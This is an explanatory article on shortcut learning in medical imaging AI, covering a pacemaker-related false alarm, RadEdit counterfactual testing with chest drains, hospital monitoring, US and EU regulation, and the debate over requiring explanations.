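Cacciapuoti and colleagues described a false alarm in the journal *Emergency Radiology*, and RT Medical, a Brazilian radiology site, gives a detailed account. Doctors had implanted a pacemaker on the left side of an 81-year-old man's chest. On the routine X-ray afterwards, AI software marked a collapsed lung at the top of the right side. His doctors disagreed but ordered more imaging to be safe, and it showed no collapsed lung.

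About 1–2% of pacemaker implants cause a collapsed lung, because the needle used to reach the vein can puncture the lung's lining. This happens on the side of the implant, so a radiologist who knew about the procedure would have checked the left lung most closely, but the software was given only the image.

The account of this case doesn't test whether the software used a shortcut by learning to associate new pacemakers with collapsed lungs. There are also more ordinary explanations. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* lists skin folds, rib edges, air pockets in the lung and tubes among the common causes of such false alarms. Running the software again on a copy of the X-ray with the pacemaker removed would be a better test for the shortcut. A single case also doesn't show how often this happens.

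RT Medical recommends that future software read the patient's records along with the image. This would probably have prevented the false alarm. But records also mention treatments, so a classifier could learn to use a written note about a drain just as it uses the drain in the image.

### Testing before installation

If a hospital or developer suspects that a classifier relies on a cue, the simplest check is to report results separately for each combination of disease and cue, as researchers do with Waterbirds. But the most informative group may be tiny. In CANDID-PTX, a public set of chest X-rays, only 1% of images show a drain without a pneumothorax, and one test set drawn from it had only 16 such images. If a classifier's true accuracy on such images were 80%, an estimate from those 16 would have a standard error of 10 percentage points.

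Testing a classifier at another hospital helps reveal a shortcut only if the cue is rarer there or is linked differently to the disease, which may not be true of chest drains.

Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, made the missing images by editing real ones. Like FastDiME, which Weng and colleagues used to remove pacemakers, RadEdit adds noise to an X-ray and has a diffusion model remove it again. But RadEdit does the opposite job, removing the disease and keeping the device. Just as Kumar and colleagues' generator deleted pacemakers along with enlarged hearts, one earlier editing method erased the drain along with the pneumothorax. RadEdit prevents this with two hand-drawn masks:

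1. Outline the pneumothorax (the edit mask) and the drain (the keep mask).
2. Add noise to the X-ray in steps, and store the noisy version from each step.
3. Estimate the noise twice, once with a text prompt that describes a normal X-ray and once without a prompt.
4. Inside the edit mask, exaggerate the difference that the prompt makes. Elsewhere, use the estimate without the prompt, so that the surroundings can adjust and no visible border appears.
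5. Remove a little noise, then restore the area inside the keep mask from the stored version.
6. Repeat from step 3 until no noise remains.

The noise estimate in step 4 is

ε = *m* · [ε₀ + *w*(ε₁ − ε₀)] + (1 − *m*) · ε₀,

where ε₁ is the estimate with the prompt, ε₀ the estimate without it, *m* is 1 inside the edit mask and 0 outside, and *w* is set to 15. A separate model then compares the change in the image with the change in its description, and the program discards edits that don't match.

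The team used this method to make 628 X-rays with a drain and no pneumothorax. For a second test, they removed the signs of COVID-19 from X-rays but kept the side markers and other traces of the hospital. In each test they compared a classifier trained on data with the spurious correlation with one trained on better data:

| Classifier | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
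| Pneumothorax, biased training data | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax, better training data | 93.7% | 81.7% |
| COVID-19, biased training data | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, better training data | 74.4% | 76.0% |

None of the edited images should show a pneumothorax, but the first classifier reported one in about 82% of them. The two classifiers scored almost the same on real images, so an ordinary test would not have distinguished them. The second classifier also serves as a check on the editing. It reported a pneumothorax in only about 18% of the edited images, and it would have reported more if the program had often left part of the pneumothorax behind.

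Pérez-García and colleagues also added pacemakers to X-rays of healthy people to test programs that outline the lungs. The score of a program trained mostly on healthy people fell from 97.4 to 85.0, where 100 is a perfect match, partly because it drew the lung's border around the device. The score of a program trained on more varied patients fell from 95.5 to 87.3. An unfamiliar device can therefore disrupt a classifier or outlining program even if the program has never learned to use it as a cue.

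RadEdit requires someone to suspect the cue and outline it. It also assumes that the cue and the disease mostly occupy different parts of the image, which is reasonable for many drains but less so for a pacemaker and an enlarged heart. The researchers warn that poor editing can also lower accuracy, which makes a comparison classifier like theirs important.

NHS England's *The RISE Tool* describes a method for testers who have only a rough idea of what might go wrong. The testers list situations that could confuse the classifier. A language model extends the list and writes prompts, which an image generator turns into images. The tool then arranges the images on a map according to the classifier's internal activations, so testers can spot clusters of similar mistakes.

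NHS England has tried RISE only on a classifier of cats, dogs and wild animals, because its volunteers could label those pictures without medical training. The classifier was 99.8% accurate on 1,467 ordinary photographs, but testers with little knowledge of AI used the map to find faults, such as a misclassified cat holding a tennis ball. The team had already thought that a ball might make the classifier mistake a cat for a dog, but a single picture can't show that the ball was responsible. One tester asked for nearly identical pictures with one feature changed, which RadEdit provides. Medical images will be harder, since only an expert can judge whether a synthetic X-ray is realistic.

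### Monitoring after installation

An AI system that performed well in earlier tests may not perform as well in a particular hospital. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* tested one product in two countries and found that results varied between centres. It recommends checking the product locally before routine use and monitoring it afterwards. RT Medical advises hospitals to record results separately for portable X-rays and for patients who have just had a procedure, and to record every case in which a radiologist disagrees with the software.

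A log of disagreements will mostly contain false alarms, because a radiologist sees the mark on the image and rejects it. Missed cases are harder to catch. Suppose 100 of 10,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, and the software has a specificity of 95%. It would miss 12 of the 100 cases at the promised sensitivity of 88%, and 38 at a sensitivity of 62%. If radiologists checked a random 500 of the roughly 9,400 X-rays that the software had cleared, they could expect to find about two missed cases at the lower sensitivity and fewer than one at the higher. That difference is too small for the hospital to tell reliably which sensitivity the software has.

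A hospital can check the software more efficiently by starting with patients whose collapsed lung (pneumothorax) later showed up on a CT scan, then reviewing how the software classified their earlier X-rays. Patients who get CT scans are not typical, but each missed case is informative, and the hospital can record whether a drain was present.

### US and EU rules

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical software before companies can sell it. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* notes that many AI products must show that they perform as well and as safely as an existing system for the same task. This requirement protects only weakly against shortcuts, because two products that both rely on drains will score equally well on a test set with many images of drains.

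The most relevant document is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance that includes an example "model card", a short summary of a product. In it, the FDA expects developers to validate performance across representative populations, address bias early and monitor products after release, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. The FDA has placed the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, but even that version would not be binding. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA as saying that its guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities".

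The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is already final, though it isn't binding either. It lets a developer describe in advance how it plans to change a product and test those changes. A developer could use such a plan to prepare for retraining a classifier if monitoring reveals a problem.

The EU's AI Act treats AI in many medical devices as high-risk, but its binding requirements for high-risk systems don't apply to these devices yet. These requirements cover risk management, training data, documentation, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July 2026. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, medical devices stay in the high-risk category, but the date from which their requirements apply moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for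 AI approved* says one reason for the delay is to give companies technical standards and guidelines to work from before the requirements take effect. Until then, the EU's older device regulations still require clinical evidence before sale and surveillance afterwards.

The amendment also allows the European Commission to limit requirements that duplicate those in device law. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Commission may do this only where device law gives equal or better protection, and must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027.

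A second proposal, the Commission's December 2025 revision of the device regulations, could change much more. It would move medical devices to another part of the AI Act. The law firm Osborne Clarke says the act would then apply to them only to a limited extent. Lawmakers considered the same move for the July amendment and rejected it. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the European Parliament would vote on the revision in December.

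The industry association MedTech Europe wants AI requirements built into device law, so that companies have one approval process instead of two. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected to the version considered for the July amendment. It argued that devices would keep the label "high-risk" without meaningful high-risk obligations, and that copying the requirements into device law would not solve this problem.

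For shortcuts, the content of the requirements matters more than which law contains them. Requiring representative training data does not remove the drain cue, because a representative sample of hospital patients with collapsed lungs includes many with drains. Either law would expose the problem if it required developers to report results separately for untreated patients.

### Whether to require explanations

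Regulators could require every medical classifier to come with an explanation of its answers, or they could require only proof that it works.

One argument for relying on validation is that patients benefit from a correct diagnosis whether or not anyone can say how the classifier reached it. Doctors have long used some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials showed that they were effective. A trial can also detect the harm from a shortcut even if nobody has identified the cue. If the screening clinic in the example had tested the classifier on its own patients, it would have measured a sensitivity of about 62% and could have rejected the product without knowing about drains.

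Explanations have worked poorly by comparison. In tests by Adebayo and colleagues, heatmaps highlighted cues that the classifier ignored. In the University of Michigan's experiment, heatmaps did little to help the clinicians whom a biased model misled. Requiring heatmaps could make a bad classifier look trustworthy.

The argument for explanations is that a trial tests a classifier only on the patients and conditions in it. The result may no longer hold when the hospital buys a new X-ray machine or sends the software to another clinic, and nobody can repeat a large trial after every change. Someone who knows that a classifier uses drains can predict that it will fail in a screening clinic before any patient is harmed. Splitting the results by subgroup can reveal a shortcut only if somebody has recorded the relevant feature, and nobody had recorded the copyright tags on the horse photographs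 until researchers examined how a classifier behaved.

Supporters of explanations can also cite Attri-Net against the worry that understandable classifiers are less accurate, since it was almost as accurate as a standard network. But Attri-Net is one design tested on one kind of image, and a busy doctor may still miss a problem that a faithful map shows.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two uses of explanations as one. The evidence against showing doctors a heatmap with every patient is fairly strong. There is better evidence for having developers or auditors search a classifier for cues before it is sold, provided they confirm what they find by changing the cue and measuring the effect. Pérez-García and colleagues describe their edited images as a complement to heatmaps, not a replacement. Requiring such a search, with results published by subgroup, would address the strongest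 points on both sides, while requiring a heatmap to be displayed would address neither side's.

### Medical foundation models

A foundation model is a large general-purpose network that developers adapt to many tasks. If its internal features contain a spurious cue, every classifier built on it can use that cue.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes PathoROB, a test of 20 foundation models for pathology, the study of tissue under the microscope. The test used 99,392 small image patches from 34 medical centres, covering 28 biological classes. Several models represented patches from the same centre as more similar than patches of the same type of tissue. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, so the models had probably learned these differences.

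This alone doesn't show that a diagnostic classifier would use them. PathoROB deliberately linked the centre to the label in the training data and found that greater access to technical cues was associated with more errors in the final task. This is good evidence that the risk is real, but the size of the effect in a hospital depends on how strongly centre and diagnosis are linked in the data used to adapt the model.

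*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* warns that forcing a model to ignore differences between hospitals could remove valid evidence along with the shortcut. Hospitals differ in their patients as well as their equipment, and a disease may look different in different populations.

### Wildlife surveys and driving

Outside medicine, too, the cases without the usual cue may be the ones that matter most. Beery and colleagues' camera-trap classifier did badly at new locations, so testing at such locations is as important for a wildlife survey as testing on untreated patients is for a hospital.

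The same applies to SAIA's finding that YOLOv8 relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Drivers already expect people at a crosswalk, so a warning would be most valuable elsewhere. A developer could test the finding on real footage by comparing detection rates for pedestrians on and off crosswalks, at the same distance and in the same light.
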